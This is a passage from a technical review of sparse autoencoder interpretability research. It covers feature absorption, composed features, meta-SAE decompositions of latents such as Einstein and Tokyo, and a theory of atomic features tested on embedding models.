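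Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this component. Switching off latent 1085 sharply lowered the model's score for the letter S relative to the other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction, switching off the remainder had no significant effect. So latent 1085 carried the spelling information along with whatever else it represents about "short".

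To count such cases automatically, they applied the following test to each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They started with the best single latent and added another whenever it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as one SAE's separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
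3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those tokens.
4. Count a case of absorption if the most influential latent leads the next by at least 1.0 on the score for the correct letter and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied a lot between letters, and had no obvious trend across layers.

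Others have since run the test on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists a mean absorption score of 0.08 for one of them. The blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, by kubadvorak, reports an average rate of 0.032, with 0.127 at an L0 of 22 and 0.010 at an L0 of 445. By this measure, absorption affects a minority of tokens, but more of them when the SAE is sparser.

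The count is probably too low, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information from the word to the position where it will answer.

### Why changing the width or the sparsity did not cure it

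Allowing more active latents lowers the rate in layer 12, but partly because the first-letter latents become less selective and fire on more words of every kind. The SAE then misses fewer words but produces more false alarms. The best L0 also differed between letters. It was around 30 to 50 for many of them, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available, so no single setting suited the whole alphabet. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption even in latents that caught most of their words.

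In the proof, the coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the whole L1 term, so tuning it changes the size of the reward for absorption but not its sign. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore favours full absorption when reconstruction is exact.

Widening the dictionary worsens absorption because it supplies more latents for individual words, each of which can absorb part of a general feature. A narrower dictionary has fewer of these latents, but it also leaves out more of what the model represents. The published version of *A is for Absorption* reports results for hundreds of SAEs, including some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and concludes that neither adjustment is sufficient. Google changed its training method in response to the problem, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites reduced absorption as a benefit of the new loss.

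The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly everything known about absorption comes from first-letter spelling, as kubadvorak points out. Spelling gives an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" starts with S every time it appears. Many general features that matter for safety may be less tightly tied to their specific cases, and the toy models suggest that absorption would then be weaker but still present.

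### Features that often occur together

Before anyone had described absorption, Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the L1 penalty would also merge features that merely occur together often. For example, a model might have three features and its SAE three latents, where features 1 and 2 are common and frequently appear together, and feature 3 is rare. The SAE may do better with one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair than with one latent per feature, even though this leaves no latent for feature 3.

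Suppose the features are perpendicular with strength 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Each time features 1 and 2 occur together, the combined latent lowers the loss by about 0.11. Each time feature 3 occurs, not having a latent for it raises the loss by 0.81. Dropping feature 3 in favour of the combined latent therefore lowers the total loss if the pair occurs more than about eight times as often as feature 3. Frequencies in language vary by far more than this, so common combinations could easily displace rare features.

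Till doubts that a wider dictionary would solve the problem. If features 1 and 2 vary in relative strength, the SAE may use a fourth latent to represent them in a different proportion, and still have none for feature 3. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the reward for combined latents, but it also reduces the pressure that makes latents interpretable. Till sees no reason to expect an intermediate value to avoid both problems, and notes that Bricken and colleagues found splitting everywhere despite trying a range of penalties.

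In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on data with known features. Each input contained exactly one feature from each of two pairs, like a shape that is either red or blue and either round or square. A toy model compressed the four features into two dimensions, with each pair on its own axis and its two members pointing in opposite directions. SAEs trained on the model's activations mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to combinations such as "red and round". Changing the learning rate or $\lambda$ did not reliably prevent this. A penalty on the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not either, because the four diagonals are spaced as evenly as the four true directions.

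This is weaker support for Till than it first appears. In one version of the experiment, the two features in an input always had equal strength. Every input then lay exactly on a diagonal, so the training data gave an SAE no evidence that each diagonal combined two features.

In a second version the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. A typical input here needs two active latents whether the SAE uses the true directions or the diagonals, so L0 favours neither. But L1 slightly favours the diagonals. If strengths range evenly from 0 to 1 and reconstruction is perfect, the average L1 is 1.00 for the true directions and 0.94 for the diagonals.

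Anders and colleagues also tried letting 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. More SAEs then found the true features, but some still learned combinations. On this mixture the average L1 is about 0.63 for the true directions and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty should favour the true features. The failures more likely happened because training got stuck in a poor solution. The experiment is very small, and the researchers expected SAEs to do better when there are many features and any particular combination is rare.

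### Two readings of splitting

If sparsity alone can produce narrow latents, there are two ways to read the families of latents that appear in large dictionaries.

The first reading is the "true features" conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, under which a latent for "the" in topology texts is a unit of the model's own computation.

Till proposes the second reading, in which the narrow latents are compounds of fewer, more basic features. The model might have one direction for the word "the", one for mathematical prose and one for topology. A small SAE has room only for common combinations, such as "the" in mathematics. A larger one can also include rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematics about topology. The latents in a family point in similar directions because they all contain "the". They become more specific as the dictionary grows, but the splits need not correspond to anything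 in the model.

Much of the evidence from comparing dictionaries fits both readings. Both predict that larger dictionaries will have larger families of latents with similar meanings and high cosine similarities. Different effects on the output do not distinguish between the readings either. A latent for "the" in topology could promote topological nouns because it is a separate feature, or because it contains a topology component that promotes them.

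The readings differ on what else the model contains. If the narrow latents are compounds, the model should use their parts as directions in other contexts, and the sum of those directions should roughly reproduce the compound. The first-letter study establishes part of this for one case. The latent for "short" is divisible, because it contains some of the model's general "starts with S" direction, and that component drives the model's answer.

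This does not show that the same is true of most split latents. The spelling result depended on probes, and researchers can train a probe only for a property they have already thought of and can label. Testing the second reading more widely requires a way to look for a latent's parts without knowing in advance what they are.

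## What do meta-SAEs reveal inside a feature?

A meta-SAE is a tool for finding a latent's parts without naming them first. It is an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It describes each of those directions as a sum of a few directions from a second, much shorter list:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, and $b$ is an offset. The number $g_{ij}$ is how strongly meta-latent $j$ fires on latent $i$, and it is zero for most pairs. The meta-SAE is trained only on the list of decoder directions, one per latent, and not on text.

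A meta-SAE must have fewer meta-latents than the original SAE has latents. Otherwise, it could give every latent its own meta-latent and decompose nothing. Having fewer forces latents to share meta-latents, and a person can then interpret a meta-latent by finding what the latents that share it have in common.

Leask and colleagues trained their main meta-SAE on the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, which they also used in the stitching experiments. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 latents. They used BatchTopK with an average of four active meta-latents per latent, so each meta-latent helped describe about 85 latents on average. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

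The researchers set the average of four themselves, so it is not evidence that latents typically have four parts. The 55%, however, is a result. If the decoder directions have length one and an average near zero, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.74 between a typical latent and its reconstruction, which would barely count as a match under the rule used in stitching.

### Einstein and "talk"

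The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Three of the same researchers, signing with their first names, gave the details in an earlier forum post (Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*). Six meta-latents fire on the Einstein latent:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
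| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The first four are what a person might list when asked about Einstein. Electricity is more surprising, since Einstein is famous for relativity and quantum theory, but Bart and colleagues point out that those concepts are rarer. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents to represent 49,152 latents, so it probably has none for relativity, and electricity may be the nearest common substitute.

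The capital E relates to the spelling of the name, not to the man. Other decompositions also include spelling. The latent for rugby contains a meta-latent for words starting with R, and the one for Tokyo contains a meta-latent for names starting with T. These parts are unlikely to be noise, since the model used the similar "starts with S" component in the latent for "short".

Other decompositions mix apt components with puzzling ones. The rest of the rugby latent consists of sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and activities or processes in general. A latent for the Android operating system contains mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A latent for democratic principles and social equality contains "themes of personal development" and conjunctions of phrases about emotions, which explain little. The researchers describe this selection as slightly cherry-picked.

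Bart and colleagues also looked at randomly chosen latents. One fires on "parted" in phrases such as "parted ways". Its meta-latents include one for ending or stopping, one for phrases such as "square off", and one for words for a part, portion or piece, which relates to a different sense of the word. The most active meta-latent fires on nearly a thousand latents (2%) and has no clear meaning. They suggest it is an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents don't capture.

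The "talk" example applies the method to splitting itself. For this the researchers trained a separate meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs at once. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, one latent fires on the word "talk", and only one meta-latent fires on it, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, seven latents take its place, and the post gives the parts of six of them. All six contain the talking meta-latent, and five add something to it:

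| Latent in the larger SAE | Meta-latents added to "talking/speaking" |
|---|---|
| "talk" | None |
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion and interview |
| "talk" at the start of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "talk" about the future, as in "let's talk about" | "let's" and "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; profane or explicit language |
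| "talking" and "chatting" | Conversation, discussion and interview |

Apart from the profanity, this fits Till's proposal that narrow latents are compounds, because the added components are not specific to talking. For example, a meta-latent for imperatives can also help describe latents about many other verbs.

However, this example is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. A broad latent such as "talk" has near-copies in several of the eight SAEs, so its direction appears several times in the training data, while a narrow one may appear only once or twice. Training therefore strongly favors giving the broad direction its own meta-latent and describing the narrow ones as that direction plus a correction. Bart and colleagues suspect that this is largely why the pattern is so neat. They also found that latents from the smaller SAEs have fewer active meta-latents on average, which fits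 this explanation.

### Do the parts identify the latent?

Leask and colleagues tested a larger sample automatically, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. The model read text that activates a latent and wrote an explanation of the latent.
2. For each meta-latent, it read the explanations and top examples of the latents on which that meta-latent fires, and described what they had in common.
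3. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, it read the descriptions of the active meta-latents and picked the latent they best fitted from five explanations. One was correct and the other four came from random latents.

It picked the correct latent 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so the descriptions usually carry information about the latent. But the test is fairly easy because the alternatives are random. "Science, famous people, German" is enough to distinguish Einstein from rugby, but distinguishing him from Thomas Edison, whose latent has a cosine similarity of 0.47 with Einstein's, would take more precise meta-latents. The test is also slightly circular, because each latent's own explanation helped shape the descriptions of its meta-latents, although it was usually one of many explanations used.

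A good score would not show that the model computes with these parts either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then gave a language model explanations of the latents and asked it to judge which tokens activate them. For the larger Pythia models, the language model did about as well on the random copies as on the trained ones. It did little better than chance in a control where every token received fresh random noise in place of its usual vector.

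The latents from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so they were easy to explain even though they didn't reflect anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues studied ordinary SAEs, not meta-SAEs, but the 73% test relies on the same kind of explanation, so repeating it on a randomised GPT-2 would be a useful comparison.

### Meta-latents and the latents of smaller SAEs

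The meta-latents often closely resemble latents from a smaller, ordinary SAE. Many have no close match among the 49,152 latents of the SAE they decompose, but they often have a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. That SAE is about the size of the meta-SAE but was trained on activations.

To test how far the resemblance goes, Bart and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar decoder direction from four ordinary SAEs with 768 to 6,144 latents, then retrained only the encoder. The modified meta-SAE reconstructed the large SAE's directions almost as well as the original. So, to the extent that the meta-SAE can describe the large SAE's latents, they are approximately sums of latents from smaller SAEs.

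A researcher who has a small SAE to hand may not need a meta-SAE. The latents in the 3,072-latent SAE with the highest cosine similarity to Einstein are these:

- economics, mathematics or physics (0.39)
- science and scientists (0.39)
- prominent figures (0.37)
- Germany or Germans (0.31)
- astronomical terms (0.30)
- WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29)

This list is nearly the same as the previous one, except for the last item. The small SAE's astronomy latent is somewhat narrower than the meta-latent. It fires mostly on words for the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, whereas the meta-latent also covers black holes, astronauts and *Star Wars*.

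The two methods overlap less in which latents they group together. Bart and colleagues linked latents of the large SAE that share a meta-latent. Separately, they linked those that resemble the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE, setting the similarity threshold so that both methods produced the same number of links. Only about 29% of the links were the same.

One reader of the post suggested a reason for such differences. An ordinary SAE is trained on far more examples of common concepts than of rare ones, but a meta-SAE is trained on every latent equally often, however rarely the latent fires on text. A meta-SAE should therefore represent common concepts more coarsely and rare ones more finely than an ordinary SAE of the same size. One of the researchers found this plausible and added that meta-SAE training also more strongly favors learning concepts that split into many latents, because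 each such concept helps describe many latents.

The same researcher expected that many of the results would look similar if each large-SAE latent were written as a sparse sum of small-SAE latents, though the team had not checked. If so, the meta-SAE is one convenient method among several, and the important finding, that the latents decompose, depends less on the quirks of meta-SAEs. But whether the parts are real features would then depend on whether the small SAE's latents are, and those may be artefacts of a small dictionary.

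The meta-latents are about as close to perpendicular to one another as the latents of the ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. Both sets are closer to perpendicular than the latents of the large SAE, as one might hope of simple building blocks, but that difference comes from the size of the dictionary. This comparison therefore doesn't suggest that the meta-latents are a more basic set either.

### Turning Tokyo into Paris

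If meta-latents are parts that the model uses, changing one should change one aspect of what the model predicts. Bart and colleagues tested this informally with a simplified version of RAVEL, a benchmark for whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. They used two cities, Tokyo and Paris, and four attributes: country, language, continent and currency. Because GPT-2 Small is poor at completing sentences about these attributes, they compared its log-probabilities for a few candidate answers instead of reading its output.

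Before any edit, the model ranked the right answer first for all four of Tokyo's attributes. Switching off the Tokyo latent and switching on the Paris latent changed all four answers to those for Paris. Each latent thus controls a city's attributes together and can't be used to change just one.

The meta-SAE divides Tokyo into city references, names starting with T, references to Japan, and a meta-latent for certain endings. Paris also contains city references, and has four meta-latents of its own: French city names and regions, features of words in Romance languages, capital cities, and the letters "-us". The researchers searched through the combinations of parts to remove from Tokyo and parts to add from Paris. Four kinds of change came out:

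| Added from Paris | Country | Language | Continent | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four of its own meta-latents | Japan | Japanese | Asia | Euro |
| Romance languages | Japan | French | Asia | Euro |
| "-us" | France | French | Asia | Euro |
| French city names and regions | France | French | Europe | Euro |

The edits in the last three rows also remove the meta-latents for city references, the letter T and Japan. The second row is the most appealing result because the model still places Tokyo in Japan but gives its language as French, and the meta-latent responsible does concern Romance languages.

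Still, the search found only four of the fifteen possible ways to change four attributes. The successful edits are nested, with each row adding one change to those in the row above. No combination changed the country without also changing the language and the currency, and none changed only the language. The experiment therefore gives more control than swapping whole latents, but not separate control over each attribute.

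Even the successful edits are not clean. In the unedited model, "Japan" was about 330 times as likely as "France". After the edit in the second row, "Japan" was still ahead, but by less than three to one.

The third row poses a different problem, because a meta-latent for "-us" should not move a city to France, and "Paris" does not end in those letters. Bart and colleagues considered whether the ending might distinguish Paris from other capitals, but found that explanation unsatisfying. More likely, the label is wrong or incomplete, and the meta-latent also encodes something French. Researchers label meta-latents by reading the latents that share them, and such a label can miss the component that matters.

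A later result further weakens the evidence from successful city edits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the RAVEL test on ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, comparing fully trained SAEs with ones whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Even SAEs with completely fixed random directions reached about 0.6. Since nearly random directions can support such edits, finding some working edits for one pair of cities doesn't show that a method has found the model's own units.

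### From "it decomposes" to "it is not atomic"

The meta-SAE results show that the decoder directions of a large SAE have a lot in common, and that people can often describe what they share. Concluding from this that the latents are not atomic requires a further inference, which readers of the forum post questioned.

The meta-SAE leaves nearly half the variance of the decoder directions unexplained, and the share is probably similar or larger for the Einstein latent. If its six meta-latents were perpendicular, their activations would account for only about 37% of the squared length of its direction, though overlaps between them could raise this figure. The unexplained part may be unique to Einstein, or it may break down further.

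The difference matters because Einstein is always a German, a scientist and a celebrity, so absorption would put all of these into one latent. That latent is a compound, but one of its components may be an atomic Einstein feature that the meta-SAE leaves in the remainder. The model can therefore have an atomic feature for Einstein even if this latent is not atomic. *MetaSAEs*, which uses a meta-SAE during training to discourage compounds, acknowledges that Einstein may still warrant a dictionary entry.

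Bart and colleagues ran one baseline in which they replaced the meta-SAE's learned decoder directions with random ones and compared how well it reconstructed the latents. They show the result only in a chart. This baseline tests whether any set of directions would serve as parts, but not whether a meta-SAE would produce apparent parts from a dictionary that has none. Testing that would require training a meta-SAE on random data, and neither the post nor the paper reports such a run.

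The choice of random data would matter, as a rough calculation shows. If the decoder directions were scattered evenly through all 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture about 6% of each decoder direction's squared length. Training the meta-SAE would raise that somewhat, but 55% is clearly far more than chance would produce.

But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes the decoder directions unevenly spread too. If the decoder directions lay in only 100 of the 768 dimensions and were otherwise random, the same procedure would capture nearly 40%, even though no direction would be a compound of any other. Much of the 55% could come from this unevenness. A fair baseline would use random vectors with the same uneven spread as the real decoder directions.

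Explained variance is also a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right parts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE, the type Leask and colleagues used for their meta-SAE, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. Their problem was harder in one respect, because it had 32 features per dimension, compared with the meta-SAE's three meta-latents per dimension. Even so, a sparse reconstruction can explain more than 55% of the variance while consisting almost entirely of the wrong parts.

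One reader objected that a small meta-SAE might compress even a perfect SAE if it could discard some rare features with little loss. One could equally describe the latents of any large SAE as "merely" compositions of a smaller SAE's latents. The reader wanted a mathematical statement of the properties atomic latents should have.

One of the researchers replied that a perfect SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. They were unsure whether such an SAE is possible or desirable, but thought ideal units of analysis should look like that. They agreed with the second point and said their contribution was to show that this kind of decomposition is possible, not that meta-SAEs are the best tool for it.

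The first reply is conclusive only if atomic features must have unrelated directions, an assumption that contradicts the "true features" conjecture. If two true features have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a single meta-latent pointing along their average would account for 70% of the squared length of both. A meta-SAE would split them into a shared part plus two small differences, even if the two features were the model's real units and the model never used their average.

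The circle that represents the days of the week raises the same difficulty. A few shared directions in the circle's plane are enough to build latents for all seven days, so a meta-SAE would decompose each day's latent, even though the circle is irreducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues. Even when a meta-SAE shows that latents share directions, we need a separate argument to show that those directions are more basic than the latents.

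Meta-latents are not guaranteed to be atomic. A meta-SAE's sparsity constraint rewards compounds for the same reason that an ordinary SAE's does, and the size of its dictionary determines how fine the parts are. The "French city names and regions" meta-latent, for example, looks like a compound of "French" and "place", and "Californian cities" looks like another compound. Bart and colleagues think it plausible that meta-latents are more atomic than the latents they describe, but they do not claim to have found true atoms. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width, and they do not expect that adding more levels of meta-SAEs would eventually reach true atoms.

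Bart and colleagues also question what "part" means, using two philosophical accounts of concepts. On the containment account, one concept has others as literal parts, so "Einstein" includes "German". On the inferential account, the two are separate concepts, and thinking of one leads to thinking of the other. A decoder direction that points partly towards "German" fits both accounts, since a latent might add the German component because the model infers it from the name. If the inferential account is right, the links between concepts could be circular, with no order from complex to simple for a meta-SAE to uncover. They lean towards containment but take no firm position.

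The strongest support for the claim that latents are compounds therefore still comes from cases like "short", where researchers removed a component and the model's answer changed. Meta-SAEs supply many candidate components for such tests, including some that nobody would have thought to train a probe for. However, the Einstein and Tokyo results come from a single meta-SAE at one layer of GPT-2 Small, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study very large SAEs such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

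## Does splitting disappear in very large dictionaries?

The evidence so far suggests that latents become narrower and more often composite as the dictionary grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this is temporary. In their theory, atomic features exist, and even small dictionaries find some of them. They predict that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough and has enough active latents.

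### A theory with atoms in it

The theory starts from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for a text $x$, whereas in earlier equations it was the list of latent activations. The columns of $A$ are the directions $a_i$ of the atoms, and $z_i(x)$ is the nonnegative strength of atom $i$. There are $M$ atoms, far more than the vector has dimensions, but at most $K$ are active on any text.

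The strengths must also be recoverable from the vector. Formally, there is a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two lists of $K$ strengths differ in at most $2K$ places, so different lists cannot give the same vector. A layer has enough space for this. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), showed that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that the next layer can read linearly.

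Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms are unique if the texts are varied enough. Every combination of $K$ atoms has to occur in some text, with strengths that vary freely. Any other dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly, and whose strengths are also recoverable, then faces these limits:

- It cannot use fewer than $K$ active entries on every text.
- If it has $M$ entries and never uses more than $K$ at once, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
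- If it has fewer than $M$ entries, it needs at least $2K$ active entries on some texts.

Nine composite latents halved the L0 in the coloured shapes example, but that code was exact only for a fixed ratio of colour to shape. The strengths vary freely here, so the example does not contradict the first limit.

Real features do not meet the uniqueness theorem's requirement of variety, because they do not occur in every combination. For example, no text is about a Labrador but not about a dog. The theorem therefore does not cover parent and child features, the main setting for absorption. Their directions are not unique even in theory, because one can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and make the parent's latent fire more strongly to compensate.

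### What a small dictionary should recover

Nobody knows $M$, and it is probably very large, so any real SAE is too small. The central result of the theory, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns SAEs of this kind. A dictionary with $m$ latents should recover the commonest atoms in its training data, and a larger dictionary should recover the same atoms plus some rarer ones. The proof assumes the following:

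- Exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input, and the SAE has the same budget of $K$ active latents.
- No atom always accompanies another. Whenever one is present, any other is absent at least some fixed share of the time.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary freely, with no combination ruled out or heavily favoured.
- The SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible at its size.
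- The SAE's own activations are recoverable in the sense above.

A dictionary with latents for "red", "square" and "red square" violates the last condition, because the "red square" direction is a sum of the other two. Ordinary SAE training allows such a dictionary, so the theorem partly excludes by assumption the compound latents at issue.

Under these conditions, the SAE recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

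where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares over all atoms rarer than the $m$-th commonest, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs.

To see how much this guarantees, suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-2}$. The sum of $j^{-2}$ over all $j$ beyond $m$ is about $1/m$, so the atom of rank $r$ is safe if $r^{-2} \ge C/m$, or

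$$r \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

The number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary's width. Widening the dictionary from 512 to 131,072 latents, a factor of 256, multiplies that number by 16. For a general exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the number grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For exponents of 1 or less, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

The constant $C$ in the published proof is also very large, exceeding $10^{180}$ with only eight active atoms. Taken literally, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing at any width that anyone could train. It is better evidence for how recovery should scale than for how many latents are atoms.

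In practice, SAEs do far better than the bound. Peng and colleagues simulated data with 4,096 known atoms, eight of them active at a time, and an exponent of 1.6 in the rule for drawing them. When the SAEs also had eight active latents, about 95% of the latents at each width matched a latent in every larger SAE, judged by when they fire.

A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE should then have one latent that fires with the parent and one for each child. Two assumptions prevent absorption. First, the SAE has a fixed budget instead of a penalty, so using fewer latents than the budget allows doesn't lower its loss. Second, a child can be much stronger than its parent. In the absorption proof by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's latent fires at the parent's strength minus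 some multiple of the child's, but a strong enough child would make this value negative, and latents cannot have negative activations.

Peng and colleagues had the theorems checked by computer, so the open question is how closely language models meet the conditions.

### Tests on two embedding models

They tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that software such as a search engine can compare texts by meaning. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, raising the number of active latents in steps from 32 to 128 as the width grew.

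**Across widths.** If small SAEs recover atoms, many of their latents should reappear in every larger SAE. Peng and colleagues counted a latent as persistent if each larger SAE contained a partner for it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, with no two latents sharing a partner:

| Width | Active latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
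| 4,096 | 32 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The figure of about 70% at width 4,096 is better judged against 87% than 100%, because a second Gemini SAE of that width, trained from a different random seed, matched only 87% of the first SAE's latents. In the Gemini SAEs, a 64-fold increase in width raised the number of persistent latents 52-fold, while the square-root law would give an eightfold increase. Common latents were also more likely to persist. At widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

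SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. By comparison, at most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which data vary most) had a match, with a median of 1%.

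This result favours SAEs over principal components, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs find atoms. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because two components that explain similar amounts of variance can rotate into each other when the data change slightly. Both SAEs may also learn a compound such as "deception in exams" if it is common in both collections.

The most surprising prediction is that large SAEs recover parent and child categories together. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: the first letter and first two letters of English words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that identified it best on half the data, then computed the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest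 at width 65,536 or 131,072.

For the geography result, the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in" because SAEs of any width failed to detect continents reliably from a city's name alone.

They also searched for hierarchies without using labels. In the largest Gemini SAE, they found 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent fires on at least 70% of the inputs that activate a narrower one. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs in a GPT-2 SAE, but the two results are compatible because Dorrell's proof assumes an L1 penalty, which the Gemini SAEs do not have. The 70% rule is also looser than Dorrell's criterion. A food latent could fail to fire on 30% of the inputs that activate a potato latent and still qualify, so these pairs do not rule out partial absorption.

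### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with what they call a molecular model. A molecule is a latent whose direction is a sum of several atoms. Suppose that the model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and that every pet is one or the other. What the SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spare for this family:

| Latents available | Directions learned | Active on a dog | Active on a cat |
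|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 pet + dog + cat | the only latent | the only latent |
| Two | pet + dog; pet + cat | pet + dog | pet + cat |
| Three | pet; dog; cat | pet, dog | pet, cat |

A dictionary with one or three latents has a latent that fires on every pet. A dictionary with two latents has no such latent, although both of its directions still contain the "pet" atom. The broad latent therefore disappears at intermediate widths and returns at large ones.

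The last step needs more than a large dictionary. If "pet" and "dog" always have the same relative strength, two molecules reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent per input, so learning a third direction would improve neither reconstruction nor sparsity. If both strengths vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, the molecule still captures seven eighths of the squared length on average. Separating the atoms recovers the last eighth, but requires a second active latent every time a pet appears. An SAE with few active latents may reduce its error more by using that latent for another feature.

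The letter "a" gives a real example. For three Gemini SAEs, this table shows how often the best latent for words starting with "a" fires on words with four particular beginnings:

| Width (active latents) | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 (32) | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 (128) | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of the words that the broad latent misses. Each contains some of the general "a" direction, as the molecular model predicts. For example, the "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. The largest SAE also has latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", but its broad latent still fires when they do.

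Several other letters follow the same pattern. However, the dip vanishes when the smaller SAEs have 128 active latents, like the largest one. The broad latent was therefore lost because the code was too sparse, not simply because the dictionary was intermediate in size. This helps anyone who wants to avoid splitting, since L0 is easier to change than width, but it weakens the claim that width alone would bring the broad latent back.

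The persistence figures based on cosine similarity can include latents that have split. In the pet example, the single family latent has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each of the two molecules and 0.82 with the "pet" atom. It would therefore count as persistent throughout, even at a threshold of 0.8, the strictest that Peng and colleagues tried, although no latent in the middle dictionary fires on all pets. Matching by activations detects splits better. An even split into three or more children fails the 0.7 threshold, though an even split into two can just pass. By this measure, the persistent share at width 4,096 is 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

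### Too few active latents

If the sparsity setting causes the splitting, we need to know how to choose it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser code that is easier to read and a denser one that reconstructs better.

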